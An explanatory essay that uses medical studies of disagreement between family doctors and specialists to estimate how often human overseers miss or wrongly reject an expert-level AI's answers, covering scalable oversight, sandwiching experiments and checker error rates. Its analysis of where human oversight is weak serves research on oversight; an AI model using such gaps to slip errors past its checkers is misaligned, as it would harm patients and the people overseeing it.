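# What the accuracy of specialist and generalist doctors implies for AI oversight

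## The question and the argument from medicine

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. This gets harder as the systems improve, because the person checking an answer often knows less about the subject than they need to judge it. Family doctors have been in a similar position for decades, since they regularly see patients whose illnesses fall within a specialist's field. Researchers have long compared the conclusions of family doctors and specialists, and more recently they have also had doctors check AI-written answers. These studies may offer a way to estimate how many mistakes people make when they oversee an expert-level AI, though applying medical findings to AI oversight requires several assumptions.

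A family doctor might have a patient with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease that thickens the heart muscle. *The Evolving Landscape of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (Parodi, Baù and colleagues, 2026) reports that an estimated one person in 500 has the disease. In roughly two thirds of patients, the heart obstructs its own outflow of blood, at rest or during exertion. In this example, the patient has the obstructive form, gets breathless on the stairs, has high blood pressure and has recently developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes. An AI system has taken the history, read the test reports and drafted a plan. The doctor can sign it, edit it or call the patient in.

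The plan adds a vasodilator, a drug that widens the blood vessels, to lower the patient's blood pressure. This is ordinary treatment for most people with high blood pressure, but in symptomatic obstructive disease it can make the obstruction worse, and Parodi and colleagues advise doctors to generally avoid it. The plan also starts a blood thinner, although the patient scores low on the usual checklist for stroke risk. This is correct, because the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2024), a summary of the US guideline, makes blood thinners the default for patients with this disease and atrial fibrillation, whatever their checklist score. A doctor who treats this patient like most patients will approve the vasodilator and remove the blood thinner.

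The patient is fictional, but the sign-off arrangement exists, at least in simulation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built around AMIE, Google's experimental medical AI. AMIE interviews the patient without giving individual advice, then writes a case note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician reads the note beside the transcript, edits it, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician remains accountable for the decision. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AMIE in inherited heart disease itself. General cardiologists assessed patients with or without AMIE's help, and experts in these diseases compared the assessments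 without knowing which ones had used AMIE.

Doctors disagree in public about whether such a sign-off helps. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association insists that physicians stay in the loop, while an opinion piece in the journal *JAMA*, co-written by the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel, argues that keeping them there may make outcomes worse. Much of the dispute, though not all of it, depends on how often doctors catch an AI's mistakes and how often they spoil its good answers. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes the view of two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. Error rates can't refute their argument, because it concerns who weighs a patient's circumstances and takes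 responsibility for the outcome.

### How doctors divide the work

A family doctor covers the whole range of illness in modest depth. A specialist, such as a cardiologist, has trained in one field, and a subspecialist in a narrower part of it, such as inherited heart muscle disease. Whether a doctor counts as a specialist depends on the case. A general cardiologist is a specialist compared with a family doctor, but close to a generalist when judging whether a rare gene variant causes disease. When comparing error rates, a generalist is therefore any doctor or other clinician working outside the narrow field a case belongs to.

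According to the American Heart Association's guideline summary, an ordinary cardiology team can start evaluating and treating this disease and follow the patient over the years, but specialised centres become important for invasive procedures and nuanced judgements. Those judgements include interpreting genetic tests and deciding whether to implant a defibrillator in someone who has not yet had a dangerous heart rhythm. O'Sullivan and colleagues note that California and New York have five such centres each, while 27 US states have none. This scarcity is one reason to want an AI that drafts subspecialist-level plans, but it also means that the person reading the draft will often not be a subspecialist.

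Doctors can involve another doctor in a case in several ways. In a referral, the family doctor sends the patient to a specialist, who examines the patient and takes over that part of the care. This step matters a great deal because patients with a suspected heart muscle disease may first be seen in primary care, as *Family matters*, a paper on European health policy, points out. In a second opinion, another doctor reviews a case that already has a diagnosis and reaches their own conclusion.

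An electronic consultation takes place without a patient visit. *From Pilot to Practice*, an evaluation of electronic consultations at a US hospital, defines one as an exchange through a shared health record or secure web platform between clinicians who need not be online at the same time. In the Dutch scheme covered by *Effect of a Multi-specialty E-consultation Service on Hospital Referrals*, a family physician asks a hospital specialist a specific question about a patient, and the specialist replies within five working days.

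In double reading, by contrast, neither doctor outranks the other. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* defines it as two radiologists of similar experience reading the same images. In European breast screening, a third reader settles disagreements. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that in the United Kingdom the second reader can choose to look at the first reader's verdict. This matters for AI because a second reader who has seen the verdict is checking an answer rather than solving the case afresh, and the two tasks may produce different errors.

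All these practices can leave two conclusions on record about one patient. Researchers call a difference between the two discordance, and they call it major if it would change the treatment. Discordance shows only that at least one of the doctors was wrong. To determine who was wrong, a study needs a reference standard, which is whatever the study treats as the right answer. This can be a later test, the judgment of a panel of experts, or quite often just the specialist's own diagnosis.

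In a referral or an electronic consultation, a doctor sends a question to someone who knows more. Supervision in hospitals usually works the same way, with a senior doctor reviewing a junior's work. Vedadi and colleagues based their model on physicians who oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants. But once the AI's draft is at subspecialist level, the physician who signs off on it has less knowledge of the disease than the draft reflects.

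### Checking, grading and scalable oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more fully, as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires one or more people to monitor the system and to intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues add that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have the control to take it. The family doctor in the example has the control but may lack the understanding. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), has warned more generally that adding a human to an automated decision does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

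People oversee AI for two separate purposes, checking and grading. In checking, a person reviews a single answer before anyone uses it, and accepts, changes or rejects it. The family doctor is a checker, and so is a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient's scan. In grading, a person or another model scores many answers to measure or train a system, and no patient is waiting for the result. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar line between real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, and systemic oversight, which covers a system's behaviour over many tasks and may lead to retraining.

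Grading matters because much of AI training depends on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) observe in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* that such methods need people who can supervise reliably, but that human experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder.

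The same mistake also has different consequences in the two settings. If a grader marks one wrong answer right and one right answer wrong, the average score is still correct, but two patients whose doctors acted on those verdicts would both be worse off.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do about the task. For instance, an AI might criticise an answer to help a person judge it, or a large task might be split into pieces that a person can judge.

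The term has covered two slightly different worries, judging by the definitions collected in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues were concerned with a limited supply of human oversight during training. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were concerned with systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Medical comparisons of generalists with specialists are mainly relevant to the second worry, a shortage of knowledge, and less to the first, a shortage of hours. The two are hard to separate in practice. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness of human supervisors partly to missing expertise and partly to the time and effort careful supervision takes. Researchers test these methods in sandwiching experiments, where non-experts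 supervise a model and experts judge the result, but *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

### Two ways to get a check wrong

A checker can fail in two directions, and the example contains both.

| | The AI's answer is right | The AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The checker accepts it** | Correct acceptance | **False acceptance**: the vasodilator goes through |
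| **The checker rejects or changes it** | **False rejection**: the blood thinner comes out | Correct rejection: the checker catches the error |

False rejection includes rejecting a right answer outright, changing it for the worse, and leaving it unused. Evaluation error is the sum of false acceptances and false rejections. The table does not cover what happens after a correct rejection. A doctor who rejects the vasodilator still has to choose another drug, and may choose badly.

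Three quantities determine the entries in the table. Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, s the share of those wrong answers that the checker catches, and f the share of right answers that the checker falsely rejects. As an invented example, suppose an AI writes 100 plans, 10 of them wrong, and a doctor catches 6 of the 10 but rejects 9 of the 90 good ones. Then p is 0.10, s is 0.60 and f is 0.10, and the doctor has made four false acceptances and nine false rejections, for a total of 13 evaluation errors.

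A doctor can reduce either kind of error alone without learning any cardiology. Signing every plan eliminates false rejections, and sending every plan back eliminates false acceptances. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, how well a person can tell errors from sound answers, from response bias, how ready the person is to report an error on given evidence. A warning to be more careful with AI may only shift the response bias, so that the doctor catches more bad plans but also wrongly rejects more good ones. Reducing both kinds of error together requires greater sensitivity. In the heart case, the doctor would need to know how the disease changes the usual rules, or at least that it might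 change them and where to look.

### The argument

The argument that medical data can inform AI oversight has three premises.

1. Discordance between generalists and specialists, properly corrected, shows how often generalists err on specialist-level cases. *This could fail because specialists are sometimes wrong too, and because the cases that get a second look may not be typical.*
2. Someone who errs when solving a case will often err when checking an answer to it. *This could fail because recognising a good answer may be easier than producing one.*
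3. A person who oversees expert-level AI stands where the generalist stands to the specialist. *This could fail because an AI may make mistakes of a kind that no specialist makes.*

Conclusion: medical data can estimate evaluation error in AI oversight.

Premise 2 looks almost obvious for the vasodilator. A doctor needs the same fact to reject the drug in someone else's plan as to avoid prescribing it. The premise is less clear for the blood thinner. If the AI's plan includes its reason, that this disease raises the risk of clots beyond what the checklist captures, a doctor who did not know this can confirm it in the guideline within a few minutes. Much of the difficulty of a rare disease is knowing what to look up, and a written answer can supply that. Some work on scalable oversight assumes that evaluating an answer is easier than generating one. Yin and colleagues point to methods that,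 on this assumption, train evaluators on easy problems and then use them on hard ones. If the assumption holds for doctors, generalists' error rate when working alone will overstate how often they miss an AI's errors.

Doctors checking a machine's advice may also make errors they would have avoided alone, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. A doctor who would have picked a safe drug unaided may go along with a confident plan that names a dangerous one. The error rate of generalists working alone is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the errors they let through as checkers. That rate is also a single number, while evaluation error depends on both s and f, and a doctor's record at solving cases does not determine how the errors divide between bad plans passed and good plans spoiled. Studies in which doctors check AI answers of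 known quality can measure the two kinds of error separately.

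## What a disagreement between two doctors measures

The first premise is that the rate at which two doctors disagree, properly corrected, shows how often generalists err on specialist-level cases. In a study of referrals to the Mayo Clinic, a large medical centre in Minnesota, the diagnosis changed for one patient in five. News reports have described this as primary care providers misdiagnosing one patient in five, but turning the figure into an error rate takes several corrections, some of them large.

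### The Mayo Clinic referrals

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such, Lohr and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 286 patients whom primary care practices had referred to the centre in 2009 and 2010. It compared each referral diagnosis with the final diagnosis and sorted the pairs into three categories.

| Final diagnosis compared with the referral diagnosis | Patients | Reported share |
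|---|---|---|
| The same | 36 | 12% |
| Better defined or refined | 188 | 66% |
| Distinctly different | 62 | 21% |

Two well-known claims come from this table. The Mayo Clinic announced in a press release, *Mayo Clinic researchers demonstrate value of second opinions*, that as many as 88% of patients who come for a second opinion go home with a new or refined diagnosis. That figure is 100% minus the 12% in the first row (the raw counts give 87.4%), and in three quarters of those cases the centre made the diagnosis more precise. The other claim, "one in five", comes from the last row alone.

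The second claim became stronger as it was repeated. In the press release, James Naessens, who led the research, said that more than one in five *referral* patients *may* have a completely incorrect diagnosis. The Mayo Clinic's video script (2017) left out both qualifications: "More than one in five patients is incorrectly diagnosed". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed, study says* limited the claim to patients who had sought a second opinion, but counted every distinctly different diagnosis as a misdiagnosis. The same article quotes Naessens warning that "it's not going to be 20 percent wrong every time" someone sees a doctor. For contrast, it cites an estimate that doctors misdiagnose about 5% of adult outpatients a year.

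The middle row is harder to interpret than either claim suggests. Suppose a family doctor refers the heart patient from the earlier example with "thickened heart muscle", and the centre changes this to "obstructive hypertrophic cardiomyopathy". That would probably count as a refinement, since the first diagnosis was correct but incomplete. But the more precise diagnosis rules out the vasodilator, so the discordance is major. The three categories compare diagnoses and don't record whether the treatment changed. The share of major discordance could therefore be well above 21%, although 88% is surely too high.

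The study is probably best read as a comparison between primary care and everything a referral centre can bring to a case, rather than strictly between family doctors and specialists. According to the press release, the sample contained every patient referred by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, plus an equal number of randomly chosen physician referrals, and the results did not differ significantly between these groups. The patients were referred to Mayo's division of general internal medicine, according to the release, but AHRQ PSNet's summary of the study (2017), on a US government site about patient safety, describes the final diagnosis as coming from a subspecialty visit.

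### Hard cases and extra information

Doctors refer the patients they can't diagnose. Van Such and colleagues describe these referrals as "undifferentiated problems", and the diagnosis on a referral form is often a best guess sent with a request for help. A family doctor who guesses wrong and asks a specialist has handled the case well, but the patient is still counted in the 21%.

The first premise is about specialist-level cases, so a sample of hard cases partly suits it. The bigger problem is that the sample leaves out patients who were never referred. Naessens worried about these patients, and pointed out that primary care providers may be more confident than a case warrants. Suppose, to invent an example, that a doctor sees 1,000 patients, refers 50 and has the wrong diagnosis for 10 of those. If the doctor is also wrong about just 2% of the other 950, that makes 19 more errors, and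 a study of referrals would find none of them. These confident mistakes matter a great deal for oversight, because the doctor who approves the vasodilator sees nothing doubtful about it.

How often a second opinion changes the diagnosis also depends on who asks for it. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (2020) reports that second opinions led to a new diagnosis in 2% to 60% of patients across earlier studies, and in about 10% in general internal medicine. It defines a second opinion as one from a doctor in the same field, so a high rate of new diagnoses does not necessarily reflect a difference in training.

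Best Doctors, a service that some US employers offer as a benefit, took requests directly from patients and completed 6,791 second opinions in 2011 and 2012. Its staff collected each patient's records and sent a summary with the open questions to a specialist. The specialists' opinions changed the diagnosis in 14.8% of cases and the treatment in 37.4%, including 10.6% where both changed. Only about a third of the patients doubted their diagnosis, and more wanted help choosing a treatment. *Virtual Second-Opinion Delivery for Oncology Patients* (Shah, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer programme at Stanford. Cancer Today reports that the programme's specialists recommended at least a minor change for more than half of 657 cancer patients. Doctors seem to disagree more about treatment than about diagnosis, but some of these disagreements may be between two acceptable plans, in which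 case neither doctor has made an error.

The second doctor also usually has more information. By the time a referral centre settles on a diagnosis, it may have ordered new scans, and symptoms have had longer to appear. Van Such and colleagues added up the cost of each referral visit and of the centre's services over the next 30 days, and found significantly higher costs where the final diagnosis was distinctly different from the referring doctor's. This is consistent with those diagnoses taking more work to reach, though some of the money may have been spent on treatment. A family doctor with the same test results might have reached the same conclusion.

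This part of the disagreement would not carry over to AI oversight if the checker sees everything the AI saw, as AMIE's overseeing physician does. The part that comes from knowing less about the disease should carry over, but the Mayo figures don't separate the two.

### When the specialist is the answer key

Hardeep Singh, a patient safety researcher who worked on the Best Doctors analysis, said in MPR News' *Second opinions are often sought, but their value isn't clear* (2015) that nobody knew whether the first or the second diagnosis was right, "or maybe both are wrong".

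The Mayo comparison has the same gap, because it uses the centre's own final diagnosis as the reference standard. Radiologists face this problem when they evaluate a new scan against an established test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that they usually assume the reference is 100% accurate, so they count every disagreement as an error in the new scan. A study built this way will record an error by the family doctor if a specialist changes a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, and a success if both doctors make the same mistake.

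A little algebra shows how much this matters. Take a set of cases that each have one right answer, and let

- D be the share of cases on which the two doctors disagree,
- e_g and e_s be the error rates of the generalist and the specialist,
- B be the share of cases on which both are wrong, and
- B_same be the share on which both are wrong and give the same wrong answer.

The doctors disagree if exactly one of them is wrong. The generalist alone is wrong in e_g − B of the cases and the specialist alone in e_s − B. They also disagree if both are wrong in different ways, which happens in B − B_same of the cases. Adding the three gives

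D = e_g + e_s − B − B_same

Only D is visible in a study of discordance, so finding e_g means assuming something about the rest. The simplest case is a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has a given disease. Two doctors who are both wrong must then agree, so B_same equals B. If their errors are also independent, meaning that the specialist is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the generalist gets wrong, B is e_g × e_s, and the equation becomes

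e_g = (D − e_s) / (1 − 2e_s)

With Mayo's D of 0.21 and a specialist who is wrong 5% of the time, e_g is 0.16 / 0.90, or about 0.18. If the specialist is wrong 10% of the time, e_g is 0.11 / 0.80, or about 0.14. In 1,000 cases, the two doctors would disagree 210 times. If the specialist's error rate is 5%, the generalist would be wrong in about 169 of those disagreements and the specialist in the other 41.

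Real diagnoses have far more than two possible answers, so two doctors who err independently will rarely give the same wrong one. Setting B_same to zero lowers the two estimates only slightly, to about 0.17 and 0.12. Assuming that the doctors err independently is much riskier, because an unusual presentation can mislead anyone, the two may have learned from the same textbooks, and the specialist has usually read the referral letter.

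Some limits on e_g hold without it. B and B_same can't be negative, so D is at most e_g + e_s, which means e_g is at least D − e_s. Neither B nor B_same can exceed e_s, so e_g is at most D + e_s.

| Specialist's error rate (e_s) | Lowest possible e_g | e_g with two answers and independent errors | Highest possible e_g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
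| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

(All rows use D = 0.21.)

The upper limit applies when the generalist repeats all of the specialist's mistakes. With two possible answers, discordance understates the generalist's error rate if the generalist shares more than half of those mistakes, and overstates it if they share fewer than half. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes the same pattern for classifiers in general. Studies often overestimate a classifier's error rate when its errors are independent of those in the reference, and can substantially underestimate it when the errors are strongly correlated. Doctors probably share many mistakes, so the estimates of 0.14 and 0.18, which assume independent errors, are more likely to be too low than too high for this set of referrals.

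A third opinion can make it possible to calculate each doctor's error rate. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, applies the same two-answer equation to computer programs that sort items into categories. Two programs give only one agreement rate, which is not enough to determine both error rates. With three programs there are three agreement rates, and the equations have exactly one solution if the programs' errors are independent and each program does better than chance. Suppose a family doctor disagrees with one specialist on 26% of yes-or-no cases and with another on 23%, while the specialists disagree with each other on 14%. Under those assumptions, the family doctor must be wrong 20% of the time and the specialists 10% and 5%. But adding a third doctor from the same medical culture does not make the errors independent. The paper also proposes a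 method for dependent errors, which picks the solution with the least dependence, but that would be optimistic for doctors who trained on the same material.

### How often specialists disagree and err

We still need a value for e_s, and a study of breast biopsies gives some idea of its size. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 practising pathologists in eight US states each diagnosed 60 biopsies from a set of 240, which came from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont. Each pathologist worked alone, from one slide per biopsy, without seeing anyone else's conclusions. The researchers deliberately included a large share of two difficult kinds: atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancer, and ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells remain inside the milk ducts.

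Three internationally recognised experts set the reference standard. They read all 240 biopsies separately and then met to settle their differences, so we can compare each expert's first reading with their final joint verdict.

| Panel's final diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed with it | Panel experts whose own first reading agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 97% |
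| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| All biopsies | 75.3% | 90.3% |

The overall figure of 75.3% would be higher in everyday practice, where atypia is much rarer. The right-hand column is more useful for estimating e_s. Leading experts disagreed with their own panel's diagnosis in about 10% of readings, and in 20% for atypia. This probably understates their disagreement, since each of them helped to decide that diagnosis. There was also no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' did.

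Differences in expertise explain little of the disagreement. The 27 pathologists who had specialist training in breast pathology, or whose colleagues considered them experts in it, agreed with the panel in 79% of readings. The others agreed in 74%, and the difference could be due to chance. Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work in which pathologists reexamined biopsies six months after diagnosing them. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of in situ carcinomas, but for only 53% of atypia.

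So a fair amount of discordance is to be expected between doctors who are equally good. If two doctors are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no cases, independently of each other, they will disagree on 18% of them. That is not far below Mayo's 21%, with no specialist-generalist gap at all. (Physicians who grade AI answers disagree with one another too, with consequences for how developers measure their systems.)

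The biopsy readings also give a rare measurement of the errors that referral studies miss, because the pathologists noted for each case whether they would have wanted a second opinion. They agreed with the panel in 63% of the readings where they wanted one and 82% of the readings where they did not, so they evidently had some sense of when they might be wrong. But they did not want a second opinion in most of their readings, and those readings contained about 800 of the roughly 1,700 disagreements with the panel. If they had sent out only the cases they were unsure of, nearly half of the disagreements would have been in cases that no one else reviewed.

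For some diseases, an autopsy can show whether the specialist was right. *Pathology and Genetics in a Global Cohort of Parkinsonian Disorders* (Wu, du Toit and colleagues, 2026) compared diagnoses made during life with the brain tissue of more than 3,000 donors, including healthy ones. Of the donors diagnosed with Parkinson's disease, 9.6% did not have the protein deposits that define it, although these patients had been ill for about 15 years on average. The error rate was 25% for multiple system atrophy, a rarer disease with similar symptoms. The comparison does not separate specialists' diagnoses from other doctors', so it gives only a rough idea of e_s.

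A review of 20 studies of Parkinson's diagnosis does make that separation. According to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for clinicians, doctors without special training in movement disorders were right 74% of the time. Experts were right 80% of the time at first assessment and 84% after following the patient for longer. These are averages over different studies, so the patients were not the same. But if the first-assessment figures applied to one set of yes-or-no cases, e_g would be 0.26 and e_s 0.20, and the two groups could disagree on anywhere from 6% to 46% of cases, depending on how many errors they shared. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 36%. Because the gap in accuracy doesn't determine the rate of disagreement, the most useful studies give generalists and specialists the same cases and score both against an answer that neither of them supplied.

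## How large the gap between specialists and generalists is

Skin cancer comes closest to meeting those conditions. Doctors can remove a suspicious spot and send it to a pathologist, so researchers usually have a diagnosis that came from neither the primary care physician nor the dermatologist. *Skin Cancer Diagnosis by Lesion, Physician, and Examination Type* (Chen, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) pooled 100 studies of how well dermatologists and primary care physicians recognise skin cancers. Its results are better evidence than discordance because they include specialists' mistakes and separate missed cancers from false alarms.

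### Skin cancer

Chen and colleagues report each group's sensitivity, the share of cancers the doctors recognised, and specificity, the share of other lesions they correctly ruled out. (In signal detection theory, "sensitivity" is a different measure that combines the two.) The figures below are for melanoma, a dangerous cancer of the pigment cells. A dermatoscope is a handheld magnifying glass with a light.

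| Doctors | Sensitivity / specificity without a dermatoscope | Sensitivity / specificity with a dermatoscope |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced dermatologists | 76.9% / 89.1% | 85.7% / 81.3% |
| Inexperienced dermatologists | 78.3% / 66.2% | 78.0% / 69.5% |
| Primary care physicians | 37.5% / 84.6% | 49.5% / 91.3% |

Primary care physicians missed about half of the melanomas even with a dermatoscope, while experienced dermatologists missed one in seven. The gap was much smaller for keratinocytic carcinomas, the most common skin cancers. Primary care physicians had a sensitivity of 81.4% and a specificity of 80.1% for these cancers, compared with 83.7% and 87.4% for experienced dermatologists with a dermatoscope. Chen said in a University of Washington news release, *Who will you contact about that worrisome skin lesion?*, that the findings should not necessarily determine which doctor a patient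 sees first.

A single accuracy figure can hide the melanoma gap or reverse it. Suppose doctors with dermatoscopes look at 1,000 lesions, of which 100 are melanomas. At the pooled rates, experienced dermatologists would miss about 14 melanomas and raise about 168 false alarms, while primary care physicians would miss about 50 and raise about 78. The primary care physicians would be right 87% of the time and the dermatologists 82%, even though the primary care physicians would miss more than three times as many melanomas. If half of the lesions were melanomas, the dermatologists would be right 84% of the time and the primary care physicians 70%.

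In signal detection theory, the usual measure of skill is

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A doctor who guesses has a d′ of zero. Applied to the figures for doctors with dermatoscopes, the formula gives about 2.0 for experienced dermatologists and 1.3 for both other groups. So primary care physicians who use the instrument may tell melanomas apart about as well as inexperienced dermatologists do, but want stronger evidence before they call a lesion melanoma. This comparison is rough, because the groups did not all judge the same lesions and a family doctor who owns a dermatoscope is probably keener on skin disease than most. Without the instrument, primary care physicians have a d′ of only 0.7, against 1.2 for inexperienced dermatologists.

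Specialists also do somewhat worse in clinics than these figures suggest. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) pooled only prospective studies, which enrol patients before establishing the diagnosis. HealthDay's *AI Achieves Comparable Melanoma Diagnostics to Dermatologists* (2026) reports that the 11 studies included more than 2,500 patients and 50 dermatologists. The dermatologists recognised 78.6% of melanomas, with a specificity of 75.2%. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues warn that many of the studies had a risk of bias.

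### Electrocardiograms

The gap looks smaller for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The 2020 meta-analysis *Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations* covered 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants. NEJM Journal Watch gives its pooled accuracy as 42% for medical students, 56% for doctors in training, 69% for practising physicians and 75% for cardiologists, a group that included cardiology trainees. Cardiologists were therefore only six percentage points more accurate than other practising physicians, and both groups got at least a quarter of the questions wrong.

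These tests are weaker evidence than the skin cancer studies. JournalFeed's *How Accurate Is Your ECG Interpretation?* reports that most had only about ten questions and that a consensus of experts usually set the right answer, which might favour cardiologists. Including trainees among the cardiologists may instead hide part of the gap. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* notes that results also ranged from 4% to 95% across all training levels.

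There is little data on practising physicians. *Assessments of physicians' electrocardiogram interpretation skill* (Cook, Oh and Pusic, 2021) appraised 85 studies of tests of this skill. Only 13 included physicians in practice, and only 16 had a low risk of bias in how they selected participants.

In *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians*, senior emergency physicians read 905 electrocardiograms from real patients during their shifts, a cardiologist reread each one, and an expert settled the mismatches. The emergency physicians' reading matched in 78% of cases, but in only 66% for identifying major abnormalities. The expert saw only the mismatches, so errors that both doctors made went unnoticed.

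### Second readings in pathology

In most fields, the only evidence on the gap is how often a specialist changes someone else's diagnosis. Pathologists have studied this most for lymphoma, a group of immune system cancers with many subtypes that need different treatments.

Özkaya, Başsüllü and colleagues (2017), in *Discrepancies in Lymphoma Diagnosis Over the Years*, report on samples that other hospitals sent to a university centre in Istanbul between 2000 and 2013. Of the 1,698 patients who ended up with a definite diagnosis, 54.4% had received the same one at the first hospital. The remaining 45.6% include many diagnoses that were vague rather than wrong:

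- For 343 patients (20%), the new diagnosis would considerably change the treatment.
- For 316 patients (19%), the first diagnosis was too incomplete to treat on, such as "lymphoma" without a type, and could have delayed treatment or led to an inappropriate one.
- For 114 patients (7%), the change hardly affected care.

One expert made all the second diagnoses, knowing what the first had been. The share of patients whose treatment would change considerably fell from 24.7% before 2009 to 14.7% afterwards, as pathologists elsewhere in Turkey adopted the international classification of lymphomas.

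Hospitals had chosen to send those samples to Istanbul, so difficult cases may be overrepresented. France's Lymphopath network is meant to avoid this by having an expert review every new or suspected lymphoma in the country before treatment. *Impact of Expert Pathologic Review of Lymphoma Diagnosis* covers 42,145 of the network's samples from 2010 to 2013. The experts changed the diagnosis for 19.7% of patients, and the change affected care for 17.4% of patients, according to The ASCO Post's *Impact of Expert Pathologic Review on Lymphoma Diagnoses*. A conference presentation by Gaulard, one of the researchers, shows that the 19.7% figure excludes 4,289 patients whose samples arrived without a diagnosis.

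Two American programmes that reviewed every case found similar rates of changed diagnoses. *Lymphoma diagnosis at an academic centre* (Bowen, Perry and colleagues, 2014) reports major changes in 14.8% of about 1,000 cases. The rate was 15.8% for diagnoses from non-academic hospitals and 8.5% for those from academic ones. *Rapid, real time pathology review for ECOG/ACRIN 1412* describes a clinical trial in which reviewers changed 16.9% of diagnoses before patients could enrol.

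Some of these changes must be specialists' errors. *Interobserver variation in classifying lymphomas among hematopathologists* compared seven lymphoma specialists' diagnoses with the consensus they later reached together. On average, the specialists matched the consensus in 86% of cases, and 3.8% of their diagnoses differed from it in a major or serious way. In the notation used for the Mayo referrals, D is 0.174, and e_s is 0.038 if the French experts' error rate is also 3.8%. The limits given there would then put the gap for lymphoma, e_g − e_s, between D − 2e_s and D, or roughly 10 to 17 percentage points.

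Disagreement rates for other cancers vary widely. *Impact of review of histopathology specimens at a tertiary oncology hospital* (Dey, Lali and colleagues, 2022) covers 700 cases reviewed in 2021 at a cancer hospital in Kolkata, which reviews every patient's diagnosis before treatment. The hospital agreed with the first diagnosis in 64% of cases, made it more precise in 14%, and differed in a minor way in 5% and in a major way in 17%. In 44 cases (6%), the two diagnoses disagreed about whether the growth was benign or malignant. The paper also cites major differences in 6.3% of cases at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas and 2.2% at the University of South Florida.

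Eight studies of gynaecological cancer found major discrepancies between the first pathology report and a second review in 0.6% to 13.5% of patients. *Relevance of minor discrepancies at second pathology review in gynaecological cancer* (Minig, Bosch and colleagues, 2019) collected those studies and added 259 patients from a Spanish centre, of whom 6.9% had major discrepancies and 26.6% had minor ones. At least 25 of the 69 minor discrepancies arose because the first report had not graded the tumour. But the paper also counted a change of tumour type as minor for many patients because they had already finished treatment.

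*Digital Pathology Allows for Global Second Opinions for Urologic Malignancies* (Shepherd and Gordetsky, 2025) reviews similar work on bladder and prostate samples. Subspecialists disagreed significantly with the original reading of bladder tumour samples in 26% to 33% of cases. For prostate biopsies, they disagreed in 44% of cases about the Gleason score, which grades how aggressive the cancer looks. This would have changed the treatment of only 10% of patients. Shepherd and Gordetsky caution that some of the disagreement is the variation expected whenever two people read the same biopsy.

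### Second readings in radiology

*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* reviews 46 studies, with rates of significant discrepancy between the two readings ranging from 0.4% to 22%. Subspecialists did the second reading in both the study with the lowest rate and the one with the highest. The lowest rate comes from 1,081 emergency head scans, in which neuroradiologists found four clinically significant errors. The highest comes from 773 cases referred to a children's hospital. According to the review, the subspecialist's reading was often also the reference standard, which may have inflated the rates.

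Two of the studies checked some of the disagreements against a final diagnosis. When the subspecialist wins a share w of the disagreements and the first reader wins the rest, the gap in error rates is

e_g − e_s = D × (2w − 1)

Neuroradiologists who reread 4,534 brain and spine scans disagreed with the first report in a clinically important way in 7.7% of cases. When those cases had a final diagnosis, the neuroradiologists were more accurate 84% of the time, which gives an accuracy gap of about 5 percentage points. At the children's hospital, the disagreement rate was 22% and the specialists were more accurate 90% of the time, so the gap was nearly 18 points. Both results assume that the disagreements with a final diagnosis were typical of all the disagreements.

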